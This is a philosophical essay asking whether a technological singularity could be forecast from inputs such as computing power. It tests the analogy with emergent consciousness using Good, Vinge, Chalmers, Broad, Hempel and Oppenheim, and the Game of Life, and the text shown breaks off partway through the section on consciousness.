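# Can a technological singularity be predicted from its inputs? Emergence and the analogy with consciousness

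## The claim, and what predicting a singularity would mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines smarter than humans drive very rapid further progress. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and several have tried to predict when it would come, usually by extending a measurable trend such as the growth in computer speed. Others think this method cannot work. In their view, a singularity would emerge from computers, data and research as consciousness emerges from brains or life from chemistry, and nobody could have predicted consciousness or life from the ingredients alone.

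Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "singularity" and "predict". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, and "predict" can mean anything from naming the year to saying that a singularity is more likely than not.

### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The statistician I. J. Good gave the core argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow, as each generation of machines designed a better one.

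In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) explains why the process should continue beyond the first machine. Suppose people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something better than the best that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers adds that each machine has to do what it is capable of doing, and he allows for "defeaters" that would stop it: disasters, lack of inclination, and deliberate prevention. He also assumes for now that intelligence is a single quantity on which any two systems can be compared.

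Good's reasoning doesn't determine whether each generation of machines takes an afternoon or fifty years to build the next, or how much better each generation is than the last.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the word popular and supplied the dates. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three need better hardware, and hardware had improved steadily for decades. From that trend he concluded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has not yet closed. He named specific years because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, and a prediction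 of "within thirty years" can be renewed indefinitely.

In the same essay, Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers responsible for it. He imagined them saying, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters".

It is tempting to see a contradiction here, but I think there is none to find in the essay.

We can use a trend in hardware to estimate roughly when machines will be powerful enough, but not to identify which experiment will matter. Similarly, someone who watches a forest dry out can expect a fire that summer without knowing who will start it. Although Sandberg lists Vinge under "prediction horizon", Vinge forecast the singularity's arrival from one of its inputs. The "opaque wall" he wrote of blocks our view of what comes afterwards.

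### One word for several events

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which he takes to be the core one, it is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.

The strict sense comes from a piece of arithmetic that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and, in its shortest form, to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

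2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Within four years there would have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers says this is physically impossible, but he thinks the process might still run far past human capacity before it reached a physical limit. Sandberg says few if any people believe in literally infinite progress, and he complains that the mathematical sound of the word "singularity" has led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

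The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the idea differently in a 1998 comment on Vinge. He separated verticality (technological development becomes extremely fast), superintelligence (someone creates an intellect greater than any human's) and unpredictability (beyond some point we can foresee next to nothing). Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom called it a purely verbal question whether a singularity would have occurred if the first two happened but the world afterwards turned out to be fairly foreseeable. He regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition.

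His complaint matters for the argument from emergence. If we define a singularity as the point where prediction fails, then "nobody can predict what follows a singularity" is true by definition, and we learn nothing about computers or minds from it. Even under that definition, someone might be able to predict when the singularity will come.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account, but warns that the accounts describe two different scenarios, one in which AI systems become superintelligent and one in which enhanced humans do. These would have different inputs, so a forecast based on computer chips would be of little use for predicting a singularity that arrives through biology. Partly because of such confusion, the word has become less common. Researchers who work on making AI do what people intend no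 longer use it much, according to AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk.

Chalmers's moderate sense of "singularity" is the useful one for testing the claim about prediction, because the loose sense includes unpredictability in its definition and the strict sense describes something physically impossible.

### What one would predict, and from what

People try to forecast a singularity from a few lower-level inputs. Computing power is the number of calculations that the available machines can carry out. Data are the text, images and other records from which AI systems learn. Algorithmic efficiency is how well a system performs with a given amount of computing, and it improves as researchers find better methods. The other inputs are research effort, whether by people or machines, and the money that funds the rest. Vinge relied on computing power. Chalmers thought in 2010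 that software was the bottleneck, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware alone.

A prediction about a singularity could address whether it will happen, when it will happen, which abilities machines will acquire on the way and in what order, or what the world will be like afterward. Vinge made a prediction of the third kind when he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work. Being able to predict one of these does not guarantee being able to predict another. For example, a person could know that machines will outdo human engineers within twenty years but have no idea what those machines will build.

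A small model in Sandberg's paper, after a sketch by Yudkowsky, shows how surprise and predictability can go together. Let human intelligence be a constant, X, and let machine intelligence climb in a straight line from far below it:

Y(t) = a + bt

People notice differences close to their own level much more than differences far below it, so the machines seem to them to improve roughly as e^(a + bt), with very little change for decades and then a leap. The leap surprises everyone who goes by impressions. But their surprise is poor evidence that the crossing was unpredictable, because anyone who knew a, b and X could have calculated its date. Y reaches X when t = (X − a)/b.

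Someone who believes in emergence will fairly object that the model assumes what is in dispute, namely that a single quantity rises smoothly as the inputs grow and that we know the level at which it starts to matter. Everyone agrees that chips and dollars can be counted, but they disagree about whether anything countable tracks the abilities that would set off an intelligence explosion.

### The argument from emergence

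Put as a chain of steps, the case against prediction looks like this:

1. Consciousness arises from matter, and life arises from chemistry.
2. Nobody could have predicted consciousness from the facts about matter, or life from the facts about chemistry.
3. A technological singularity would stand to its lower-level inputs as consciousness stands to matter and life to chemistry.
4. So nobody can predict a technological singularity from its lower-level inputs.

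Most scientists accept premise 1. Premise 2 concerns a hypothetical spectator who knew all the chemistry of the early Earth but had never seen a living thing. Premise 3 draws the analogy. For it to hold, whatever feature of consciousness would have kept the spectator from predicting it must also be present in a singularity. It isn't enough that brains and data centres are both complicated, or that both have to do with minds. One reason to doubt the analogy is that Chalmers, for the purposes of his argument, measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a singularity in his sense could take place among machines with no inner life.

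A fictional news story in the December 2016 issue of *Physics Today* states the idea unusually directly. In *Emergent consciousness decoded*, the physicist LaSala (2016) imagines that computer scientists have built self-aware AIs, and have in that sense explained consciousness, but "cannot predict a system's behavior in detail" or specify what tips such a system into being conscious. Blau (2016) explains in *Physics in 2116* that the magazine had asked readers for a news story about a discovery made in the year 2116 and received nearly 200 entries. LaSala's was a runner-up, and its printed page is dated December 2116.

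The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence, but it is instructive because it later partly contradicts its opening claim that emergent minds are unpredictable. An AI called SAMI 9000 lets its human colleagues map its neural network while it drifts in and out of consciousness. SAMI then searches the recordings and finds a pattern at the tipping point. The team can then use the interactions between a system's parts to work out which final states the system might reach, but outside disturbances still determine which one it does reach. The story is also about machines becoming conscious, and contains no intelligence explosion.

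Three kinds of evidence bear on premise 2. Philosophical work on emergence addresses whether arising from simpler parts makes a thing unpredictable. The history of chemistry and biology supplies cases in which somebody did, or did not, work out a property from the parts before anyone had observed it. Mathematical results on chaos and computation give the premise its most exact support where they apply. Premise 3 depends on a close comparison of a singularity with consciousness. Experiments on language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text, also bear on premise 3 because they show how far researchers can infer the abilities of large systems from those of small ones.

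The record of past forecasts and economic models of growth bear directly on the argument's conclusion. If forecasts from inputs work, at least one premise is false, however plausible it looked. Failed forecasts would give the argument only limited support, because forecasters go wrong for many reasons unrelated to emergence. A separate argument uses no analogy. A singularity would consist largely of discoveries, and anyone who foresaw a discovery in full would already have made it.

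### In principle and in practice

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle. Nothing would be uncertain to this being, which later writers named Laplace's demon. An article in Quanta Magazine (2025) describes limits that physics has since found on such prediction. Unmeasured quantum particles have no precise positions. Chaotic systems magnify the smallest error, so forecasting the weather fifty years ahead would require infinitely precise knowledge of the present. Physicists have recently added undecidability, a limit that goes beyond chaos.

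The demon helps separate two meanings of "unpredictable". Something is unpredictable in practice if actual people, with their instruments and computers, cannot foresee it, and unpredictable in principle if even an ideal reasoner who had all the lower-level facts could not. Chaos alone makes a system unpredictable only in practice, since a demon with perfect knowledge could still foresee its behavior. Philosophers make a related distinction between weak emergence, where the higher-level facts follow in principle from the lower-level ones, and strong emergence, where they do not.

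Premise 2 can be read as a claim about practice or about principle. As a claim about practice, it is surely true of the early Earth, because there were no chemists to make the prediction. But practical limits shift as tools and theories improve, so a conclusion based on them would mean only that nobody can make the prediction yet. As a claim about principle, premise 2 would support a conclusion that no advance in method could overturn, but it is far from obvious. Someone could mistakenly defend the premise as a claim about practice, by pointing out that nobody foresaw life, and then draw the conclusion that only the claim about principle supports.

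The demon also differs from any real forecaster because it has every fact, while the inputs to a singularity are a few totals, such as the number of calculations, the number of researchers and the amount of money. Two worlds could match on all of these totals and still differ in whether anyone had found the right algorithm. So the totals may well not determine the outcome, even though the complete facts do. The argument's conclusion would then be true as worded but much less dramatic than it sounds, because forecasters can look at more than totals, for example by testing the machines that already exist.

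### Dates and odds

A point forecast names a single outcome, such as a machine surpassing human engineers in 2029, while a probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each of many possible outcomes. The probabilities can be well known even when a reliable point forecast is impossible. For example, nobody can say when a given radioactive atom will decay, but its half-life precisely determines the chance that it will decay in any given period.

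The best-known forecasts of a singularity were closer to probability estimates than to predicted dates. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that doesn't show it was unreasonable to put the probability slightly above one half. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put his confidence that it would come before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

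Vinge, too, hedged more than his dates suggest. In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked the possibilities by likelihood, though he said it would be foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very sudden takeoff from a widely distributed network of machines. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. The economist Robin Hanson, who had organised the discussion, objected that Vinge seemed to be using "singularity" to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans, while leaving his opinions about timing and speed outside the concept and undefended. The objection is fair, because nobody can score a forecast if its author won't define the event.

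Once probabilities are allowed, the claim that a singularity cannot be predicted from its inputs becomes very strong. It is no longer enough to show that the inputs fail to yield a date. They would have to make no difference to the odds. Writing S for the arrival of a singularity by some given year, and I for everything known about the inputs, the claim in its full form is that

P(S | I) = P(S)

Hardly anyone who thinks about it will accept this claim. Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-equivalent machines before there was hardware as powerful as a human brain, and he described a future in which hardware stops improving and the singularity never comes. Someone who learned that chips had permanently stopped improving ought to think an early singularity less likely, even if the singularity would be emergent. A more defensible version is that the inputs do change the odds,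 but too little to narrow the plausible dates to a useful range.

Waiting for a singularity cannot settle how wide the range is, because the event would happen at most once. A forecaster who gives events a 70 per cent chance shows skill only over many forecasts, when about seven in ten of those events happen. For a singularity, the only large supply of cases is the smaller events along the way, above all the abilities that machines acquire one after another.

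## What emergence means, and whether it implies unpredictability

If emergence means only that a whole has properties its parts lack, it does not imply unpredictability. No single molecule has a pressure, yet engineers routinely calculate the pressure of gases. The argument that a singularity cannot be predicted because it would emerge from simpler parts therefore needs a more demanding definition of emergence. Philosophers have been proposing such definitions since the 1840s.

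### Mill and the adding up of causes

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked what happens when several causes act together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he divided causal laws into two kinds. When two forces pull on a particle, their joint effect is the sum of the effects that each would have had alone, and Mill called laws of this sort homopathic. Other causes don't add up. Sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid react to give salt and water:

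NaOH + HCl → NaCl + H₂O

When an acid reacts with a base, the result is in no sense the sum of what each does separately. Mill called laws of this sort heteropathic, and he believed that chemistry and biology contained them. He thought that however much we learned about the ingredients of a living body, we could never work out the action of the whole body by adding up their separate actions.

But an effect can be predictable even when it isn't the sum of what each cause would produce alone. A chemist who knows the reaction above can calculate how many grams of salt it will yield. Similarly, if progress in AI depended on computing power multiplied by research effort, neither would contribute a fixed amount by itself, but a forecaster who knew both could multiply them to predict progress.

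### Broad's archangel

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) made the connection with prediction explicit in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*. He was looking for a middle position in a dispute about life. Mechanists held that physics and chemistry account for everything a living body does. Some of their opponents, the vitalists, attributed its behaviour to an "entelechy", an extra ingredient found only in living things. Broad thought that a living body might have no extra ingredient and still behave in ways that nobody could deduce from physics and chemistry.

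Suppose parts A, B and C stand in a relation R and make up the whole R(A, B, C). He calls a property of this whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other forms. The parts and their arrangement still fully determine the property, so any whole with the same parts in the same arrangement also has it.

The words about other wholes matter because knowledge of the parts alone is never enough. Even if we know how much water each of two taps delivers in a minute, we can't assume that the two together deliver the sum, since taps on the same pipe may slow each other down. We also need a law of composition, which describes how the separate effects combine, and we can learn it only by studying wholes. In mechanics one such law works nearly everywhere, so a person who has never seen a clock can predict how it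 will run from a description of its springs and wheels. Broad knew of no such law in chemistry, and he wrote that a chemist had to examine silver chloride to learn its properties.

To show that he did not mean a shortage of human brainpower, he imagined a "mathematical archangel", a being with unlimited mathematical skill who can see the structure of atoms. If chemical compounds are emergent, the archangel can no more predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample than we can. If they are not, it can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine in a ratio of one atom to three, and that the result, ammonia, is a gas that dissolves readily in water. Even then, it could work out what ammonia would do to the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves, but it could not know that a smell would accompany these changes, or which smell, unless someone told it or it had smelled ammonia.

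Broad was more confident that the smell was emergent than that the properties of silver chloride were. He conceded that for anything that consists of matter in motion, such as breathing, the emergence might be only apparent, and might reflect our ignorance of fine structure or our poor mathematics. This was prudent, since physicists soon began to calculate chemical bonds from quantum mechanics. He made no such concession for smells and colours. The part of his doctrine that best withstands scientific progress is therefore about qualities of experience. Designing a better machine is something a system does, so that part of the doctrine does not cover it.

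### The first instance

Broad pictured nature as a series of orders, with living bodies, for example, above the chemical compounds that make them up. A trans-ordinal law connects one order with the next. Under such a law, any whole made of lower-order things in a certain arrangement has a certain property, and nobody can deduce this from the laws of the lower orders. He suggested the power of reproduction as a possible example. Much about how the heart beats, however, might follow from ordinary chemistry and mechanics once we know how the body is built.

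In his view, such a law is not mysterious. Once scientists know it, they can use it to predict and control things, as they can with any other law. It is peculiar only in that, to discover it, "we must wait till we meet with an actual instance".

Broad never discussed a singularity, but his account gives opponents of forecasting a stronger argument than simply calling the singularity emergent. Suppose that a trans-ordinal law connects some arrangement of computers, data and researchers with an intelligence explosion. People could learn the law only after an explosion had happened, so they could use it to predict later explosions but not the first, which is the one they want to foresee. The success of chemists in predicting reactions doesn't answer this argument, because chemists have had samples to study.

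One weakness of this argument is its use of the word "first", since everything is the first of its kind under a narrow enough description. Emergentists use "novelty" to mean a fundamentally new type of property, one that the properties and relations of the parts do not constitute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the first object to weigh exactly 157.6819 kilograms, which is new but not in the emergentists' sense. A singularity would be unprecedented, but that doesn't establish whether it would also need a law of its own.

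Intermediate cases may also reveal the law. Broad described how chemists find regularities among compounds by keeping the structure fixed and varying one constituent, replacing chlorine with bromine or iodine, to see how the properties change. AI researchers can do something similar when they train models that share a design and differ only in size. A defender of the first-instance argument can answer that chlorides, bromides and iodides belong to the same order, so chemists who compare them already have instances to study. The dispute then depends on whether machines that do part of the work of designing their successors are early instances of an intelligence explosion or merely ingredients of one, which the concept of emergence does not settle.

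The philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) replied more directly in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They called untenable the view that nobody could predict such phenomena before first observing them. A footnote attributes this view to Broad. Their counterexample was the element germanium, which chemists discovered in 1886. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev had used the periodic patterns among the known elements to predict its existence, several of its properties and those of several of its compounds. Hempel and Oppenheim also cited the atomic bomb, whose explosion physicists predicted from principles they had already established.

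Broad claimed that chemists must study samples of a compound to learn its properties. Germanium is evidence against this, since Mendeleev described several of its compounds before anyone had found the element. It is a less encouraging model for forecasting a singularity, because germanium filled a gap between known elements in a table, and a singularity would lie beyond the end of any series we have. The atomic bomb is a closer parallel. Nobody had seen a runaway process on that scale, but physicists foresaw it because they understood each of its steps. So a first instance can be predictable when the steps are familiar and only their combination is new. Anyone making the first-instance argument must therefore defend a narrower claim, that some step on the way to an intelligence explosion is unlike anything researchers can study earlier.

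### Weak and strong emergence

Much confusion about prediction comes from using "emergence" for two different ideas, which *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) separates. A high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain", and weakly emergent when those truths are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". Philosophers in Broad's tradition usually mean the strong kind, and scientists who study complex systems usually mean the weak kind.

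Chalmers's example of weak emergence without strong emergence is the glider in the Game of Life, a simulation that the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of squares, each of them live or dead. At every step a live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead square comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live. These rules are about single squares and their neighbours, and none of them is about movement. But here is what happens to one group of five live squares:

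```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps the original shape reappears, one square down and one to the right. It keeps moving across the grid this way unless something gets in its way. Few people who read the rules would expect this, but anyone with a pencil can derive it from them in a few minutes.

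The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a condition that doesn't depend on what people expect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a large-scale state is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale dynamics and the external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by working through all the interactions that lead up to it. A lone glider seems to fail this test. It moves one square down and one to the right every four steps, so we know that after 4n steps it will be n squares down and n to the right, without simulating the steps between. Crowded grids, where patterns collide, are better candidates, since there may be no shortcut to their outcome.

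Even where Bedau's condition holds, anyone who can run the simulation before the events happen can predict them, as weather forecasters do. Nobody can simulate the world's AI research chip by chip, so this is of little help in forecasting a singularity. But the obstacle there is the size of the calculation, which would be just as large if nothing new emerged.

Even strong emergence need not make a phenomenon unpredictable, though it does rule out predicting it from physics alone. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness, and he illustrates it with a colour-blind scientist who knows all the physical facts about brains but cannot deduce what seeing red is like. He also thinks that brain states determine conscious states by laws of nature. Consciousness then supervenes on the brain, meaning that there can be no difference in a person's consciousness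 without some difference in the brain. If he is right, someone who knew the connecting laws could predict conscious states from physical ones.

The absence of strong emergence doesn't guarantee that we can predict, either. Chalmers supposes that an ideal reasoner could deduce the facts of chemistry, biology and economics from a complete catalogue of the physical facts, together with the facts about consciousness. No forecaster has that catalogue, because it covers all of space and time, including the future. The moment when a radioactive atom decays is also unpredictable, though the decay isn't a higher-level phenomenon. Karl Popper treated emergence as a name for chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as reasoning that if the universe were fully deterministic, nothing would be unpredictable in principle, and concluding, "So evolution cannot be emergent." But a fully deterministic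 system can have surprising high-level patterns, as gliders show.

### Is emergence a fact about us?

Several critics have argued that people who call a property emergent are describing the state of their own knowledge. Hempel and Oppenheim made the case most carefully. They held that it is pointless to ask whether a property of a whole is emergent without specifying what counts as a part, which attributes of the parts are considered, and which theory is used to derive the property from them.

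One is what counts as a part. We can add up the volumes of the bricks in a wall to get the volume of the wall, but we can't do the same with its molecules. Another is which attributes of the parts we may use. If we may use all of them, nothing is ever emergent, because one attribute of hydrogen is that it forms a transparent liquid when it combines suitably with oxygen. They credit this observation to their friend Kurt Grelling. Finally, we must say which theory we are allowed to reason with. When a wire joins pieces of copper and zinc that stand in sulphuric acid, a current flows. The current is inexplicable to someone without a theory of batteries, and predictable to someone who has one. Their definition therefore has three blanks to fill:

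A property W of a whole is emergent relative to a theory T, the whole's parts Pt and their attributes G if we cannot use T to deduce W from G.

They concluded that a trait that is emergent relative to today's theories may not be emergent relative to later ones. Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 account of how one theory reduces to another shaped much of the later debate, reached the same conclusion. Since no scientific theory is certain to be final, a trait that now belongs to one science may later be explained by another.

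The argument from emergence becomes more precise and less alarming when we specify the parts, attributes and theory from which a singularity is to be predicted. Suppose the parts are the world's computers and laboratories, the attributes are totals such as the number of calculations and the amount of money, and the theory is whatever economists and computer scientists now accept. An intelligence explosion may well be emergent relative to these. It could stop being emergent if forecasters added an attribute, such as how well current machines do research, or if someone found a better theory of how machines learn.

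Emergentists can answer that this changes the subject, because Broad asked what an archangel could deduce, and an archangel isn't limited to the theories of 1925 or 1948. They can also ask which laws theory T may contain. If T may include a law that molecules built like ammonia smell the way ammonia does, then the smell is deducible and no longer emergent, but only because we have added Broad's trans-ordinal law to the theory and called it chemistry. This is a good reply, and it preserves a sense in which a property could be emergent absolutely. But showing that a singularity is emergent in that sense would require an argument about every possible theory of its parts, and the failures of present theories are weak evidence about all possible theories.

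Chalmers (1990) reached a similar view by different reasoning in *Thoughts on emergence*, an internet newsgroup post he wrote as a graduate student. He wrote that "Emergence is a psychological property." Whether people call a property emergent depends partly on how interesting they find it and partly on how hard it is for them to deduce. One of his examples was a computer operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users. That number follows from the design, although nobody chose it. He ended by favouring two descriptions of emergence. In the first, simple mechanisms combine in simple ways to produce complex and interesting behaviour. In the second, a designed system has interesting properties that were not among the designer's goals.

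The second description fits language models fairly well, since engineers choose the design and the training data and then find out what the model can do. But a property that nobody intended may still be foreseeable. An administrator who recorded the operating system's response times with 10, 20 and 30 users might have foreseen the trouble.

Bedau's condition doesn't depend on anyone's psychology, since a shortcut to the outcome either exists or doesn't, whoever is observing. But this defends only weak emergence, in which the facts remain derivable. In 1990 Chalmers saw "not the slightest evidence" for strongly emergent properties, which no deduction could reach, except perhaps in the case of consciousness. When he reprinted the passage in 2002, he had softened it to "little evidence", and by then he considered consciousness a clear case.

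In *Emergent Properties*, an online notebook he began in the 1990s, the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that we can never establish that a property is beyond all prediction. We can know only that "it cannot be predicted by us, with our current abilities". He adds that scientists usually notice a large-scale phenomenon first and invent the small-scale theory afterwards, so whether a theory gets credit for predicting something often depends on what people happened to observe first.

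Shalizi proposes a definition under which emergence helps prediction. One set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other and can be predicted more efficiently. He defines efficiency using information theory. His example is a simple gas. Tracking its molecules would require an astronomical number of positions and velocities, but its pressure, volume and temperature are only three numbers, related by a short equation. If a singularity were emergent in this sense, it would be easier to forecast from a few large-scale quantities than from the details.

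A property may be unpredictable even if no one can prove that it is. Emergentists can also deny that their case rests on a record of failed attempts. Broad's argument about the smell of ammonia and Chalmers's about the colour-blind scientist are meant to show, from the nature of the facts in question, that those facts couldn't be deduced from any theory of the lower level. These arguments are disputed, but they are the right kind of argument. Anyone who says that a singularity is unpredictable in principle needs one too, and mentioning consciousness doesn't provide it.

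Shalizi overreaches in one place, and the mistake is useful because it isolates what Broad was worried about. He argues that "supervenes on" just means "is a function of", and that reductionists ask for nothing more. Write u for a higher-level property and l for the lower-level facts. Supervenience then says that

u = f(l)

for some function f. But there can be such a function without anyone being able to work it out from the lower-level facts. Broad accepted that the elements and their arrangement fix the properties of silver chloride, and still thought that chemists had to look at some to learn what those properties were. In these terms the first-instance problem is that we know f only at the points we have sampled and want its value at a point outside them. Sometimes that is easy and sometimes it is hopeless. It depends on how f behaves, which is something to investigate case by case.

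### Does the word explain anything?

In a 2007 post, *The Futility of Emergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people offer "emergence" as an explanation when it explains nothing, and that the term is empty because it excludes nothing. When a commenter suggested superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergent phenomena, he agreed, and added that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were examples too. A metal's failure to superconduct also results from how its parts interact.

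*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a 2017 post on the discussion site LessWrong, defends the word "emergence" by proposing that a property is not emergent if the parts have it to any degree. By this standard, mass, size and electric charge are not emergent, and the claim that consciousness emerges from neurons would be false if a single neuron turned out to be slightly conscious. This gives the word some content, but not much, because, as Chalmers had already noted, file cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties by such a standard.

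Another post, *Is Emergence Magic?* (2025), objects that Yudkowsky criticised weak versions of the idea and ignored its leading proponents. The objection is fair in Broad's case. His definition excludes clocks and everything else whose behaviour follows from laws that hold in simpler systems. It also has a definite consequence, that an archangel without samples could not predict emergent behaviour. Broad did not offer emergence as an explanation. Samuel Alexander, another British emergentist of the period, wrote that the existence of emergent qualities "admits no explanation" and that we should accept it with "natural piety".

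The complaint does apply to loose uses of the word "emergence" in discussions of AI, such as the claim that a singularity will be emergent and therefore unpredictable. Slow, steady improvement in AI would also emerge from chips, data and research, and so would a long stagnation. If the word applies equally to all three outcomes, we can't use it to decide which to expect or to conclude that none of them is foreseeable.

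### Defining emergence by what it does

Many philosophers now leave prediction out of the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets even Broad this way, treating the archangel's failure to predict as a consequence of emergence rather than its definition. On this approach, a property is emergent because it has causal powers of its own. Brian McLaughlin's version requires that the property supervene on properties of the parts as a matter of natural law but not of logic, and that some of the laws connecting them be fundamental.

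Jaegwon Kim argued that emergent properties only seem to have causal powers of their own. Suppose that an emergent property M, with physical base P, seems to cause a later emergent property M\*, with physical base P\*. M can cause M\* only by causing P\*. But P is enough to produce M, so if M is enough to produce P\*, then P is too, and M adds no further causal contribution.

Some of his opponents deny that an emergent property rests on a base that exists at the same moment. Timothy O'Connor holds that earlier conditions cause the emergent property, as one event causes another. Paul Humphreys proposes that the lower-level properties fuse and stop existing separately, so no base remains to compete with the new property. His model case is quantum entanglement, and it isn't clear how far the proposal applies beyond it.

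Jessica Wilson, in *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021), defines strong and weak emergence by comparing a feature's powers with those of its base, not by whether anyone can predict the feature. A strongly emergent feature has at least one power that its base lacks. A weakly emergent feature has only some of its base's powers, which makes it distinct from the base.

This approach gives emergentists their best answer to critics who say that emergence is only ignorance, because new causal powers would exist whether or not anyone knew about them. But it makes the claim about a singularity harder to believe. If strong emergence of this kind occurred in a data centre and affected what the machines did, some chips would have to deviate from the behaviour specified by their circuits and programs. Engineers test chips for such deviations and treat them as faults. Wilson's weak emergence doesn't require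 any deviation, but if all of a feature's powers belong to its base, we have no reason to think the feature would surprise someone who understood the base.

### Unpredicted and unpredictable

An event can be predictable even if nobody predicted it. The early Earth had no chemists to predict the origin of life, and in other cases people may have had the right theory but never done the calculation. Someone who reads the rules of the Game of Life may not foresee the glider, but could discover how it moves by applying the rules four times to its starting pattern.

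Whether someone could have predicted a property also depends on what they knew. A person in 1870 who lacked any law connecting the structure of molecules with their effect on polarised light could not have deduced that a solution of sarco-lactic acid would rotate it. Hempel and Oppenheim used this acid as an example because the deduction is easy with the law. One carbon atom in the molecule holds four different atoms or groups, and under that law a molecule with one such atom will rotate the light. Anyone who claims that a singularity is unpredictable should likewise specify the knowledge or methods they have in mind, since "unpredictable with the methods that forecasters have in 2026" is much easier to defend than "unpredictable with any methods at all".

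One can test a claim that an event was unforeseeable by trying to derive the event from only the information available beforehand. The test is somewhat biased towards predictability, because people who already know the answer tend to find a path to it. That is why Mendeleev's forecast of germanium, published fifteen years before anyone could check it, is more impressive than any reconstruction. Still, a fair reconstruction that succeeds does refute the claim, while one that fails doesn't show whether the missing piece was a fact, a theory or more computing time.

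## The analogy with consciousness

Consciousness is the best candidate for something that nobody could predict from its ingredients, however much they knew and however well they reasoned. Comparing a singularity to consciousness helps the case against forecasting only if a singularity would be unpredictable for the same reason, so we need to know why consciousness might be unpredictable.

### The colour-blind scientist and the zombies

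In these arguments, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. Chalmers gives two reasons to think that nobody could deduce the facts about consciousness from physical facts.

In one thought experiment, a colour-blind scientist knows all the physical facts about brains but not what seeing red is like. In the best-known version, which the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982, Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees a tomato, she seems to learn something. But she already knew all the physical facts, so what she learns doesn't follow from them.

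The other is a world physically identical to ours in which nobody experiences anything. Philosophers call its inhabitants zombies. If your zombie twin stubbed a toe, it would yell but feel no pain. Chalmers claims only that the description of this world is coherent, not that zombies exist. Write P for all the physical facts and Q for some fact about experience, such as that you are in pain. If P entailed Q, then "P and not Q" would be a contradiction, like "a triangle with four sides". Since "P and not Q" seems coherent, P apparently doesn't entail Q.

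Chalmers concludes that the laws connecting brains with experience are basic laws of nature, which nobody could derive from physics, so consciousness is his one clear case of strong emergence. He thinks an ideal reasoner who knew the facts about consciousness as well as the physical facts could deduce everything else, including economics. But he allows that some other high-level facts might be strongly emergent because they depend on consciousness. A stock-market panic, for instance, may consist partly of fear.

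In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which is a matter of engineering and economics. A leading defender of the strong emergence of consciousness therefore includes such events among the things his ideal reasoner could deduce. So his argument that consciousness is strongly emergent does not show that a singularity would be too.

### Physicalist replies

*A landscape of consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024) arranges theories of consciousness on a spectrum from physicalist to nonphysicalist. Physicalists, who hold that consciousness is wholly physical, have several replies to the Mary and zombie arguments.

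Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He thought we can't really imagine knowing every physical fact, so we imagine someone who merely knows a great deal. If Mary knew every physical fact, she would know exactly how red things would affect her. Nobody could trick her with a blue banana, because she would recognise her reaction as the one that blue things cause.

David Lewis held that Mary gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red, but learns no new fact. Someone who has read every book about bicycles likewise gains an ability when they first ride one. Jackson later gave up his argument.

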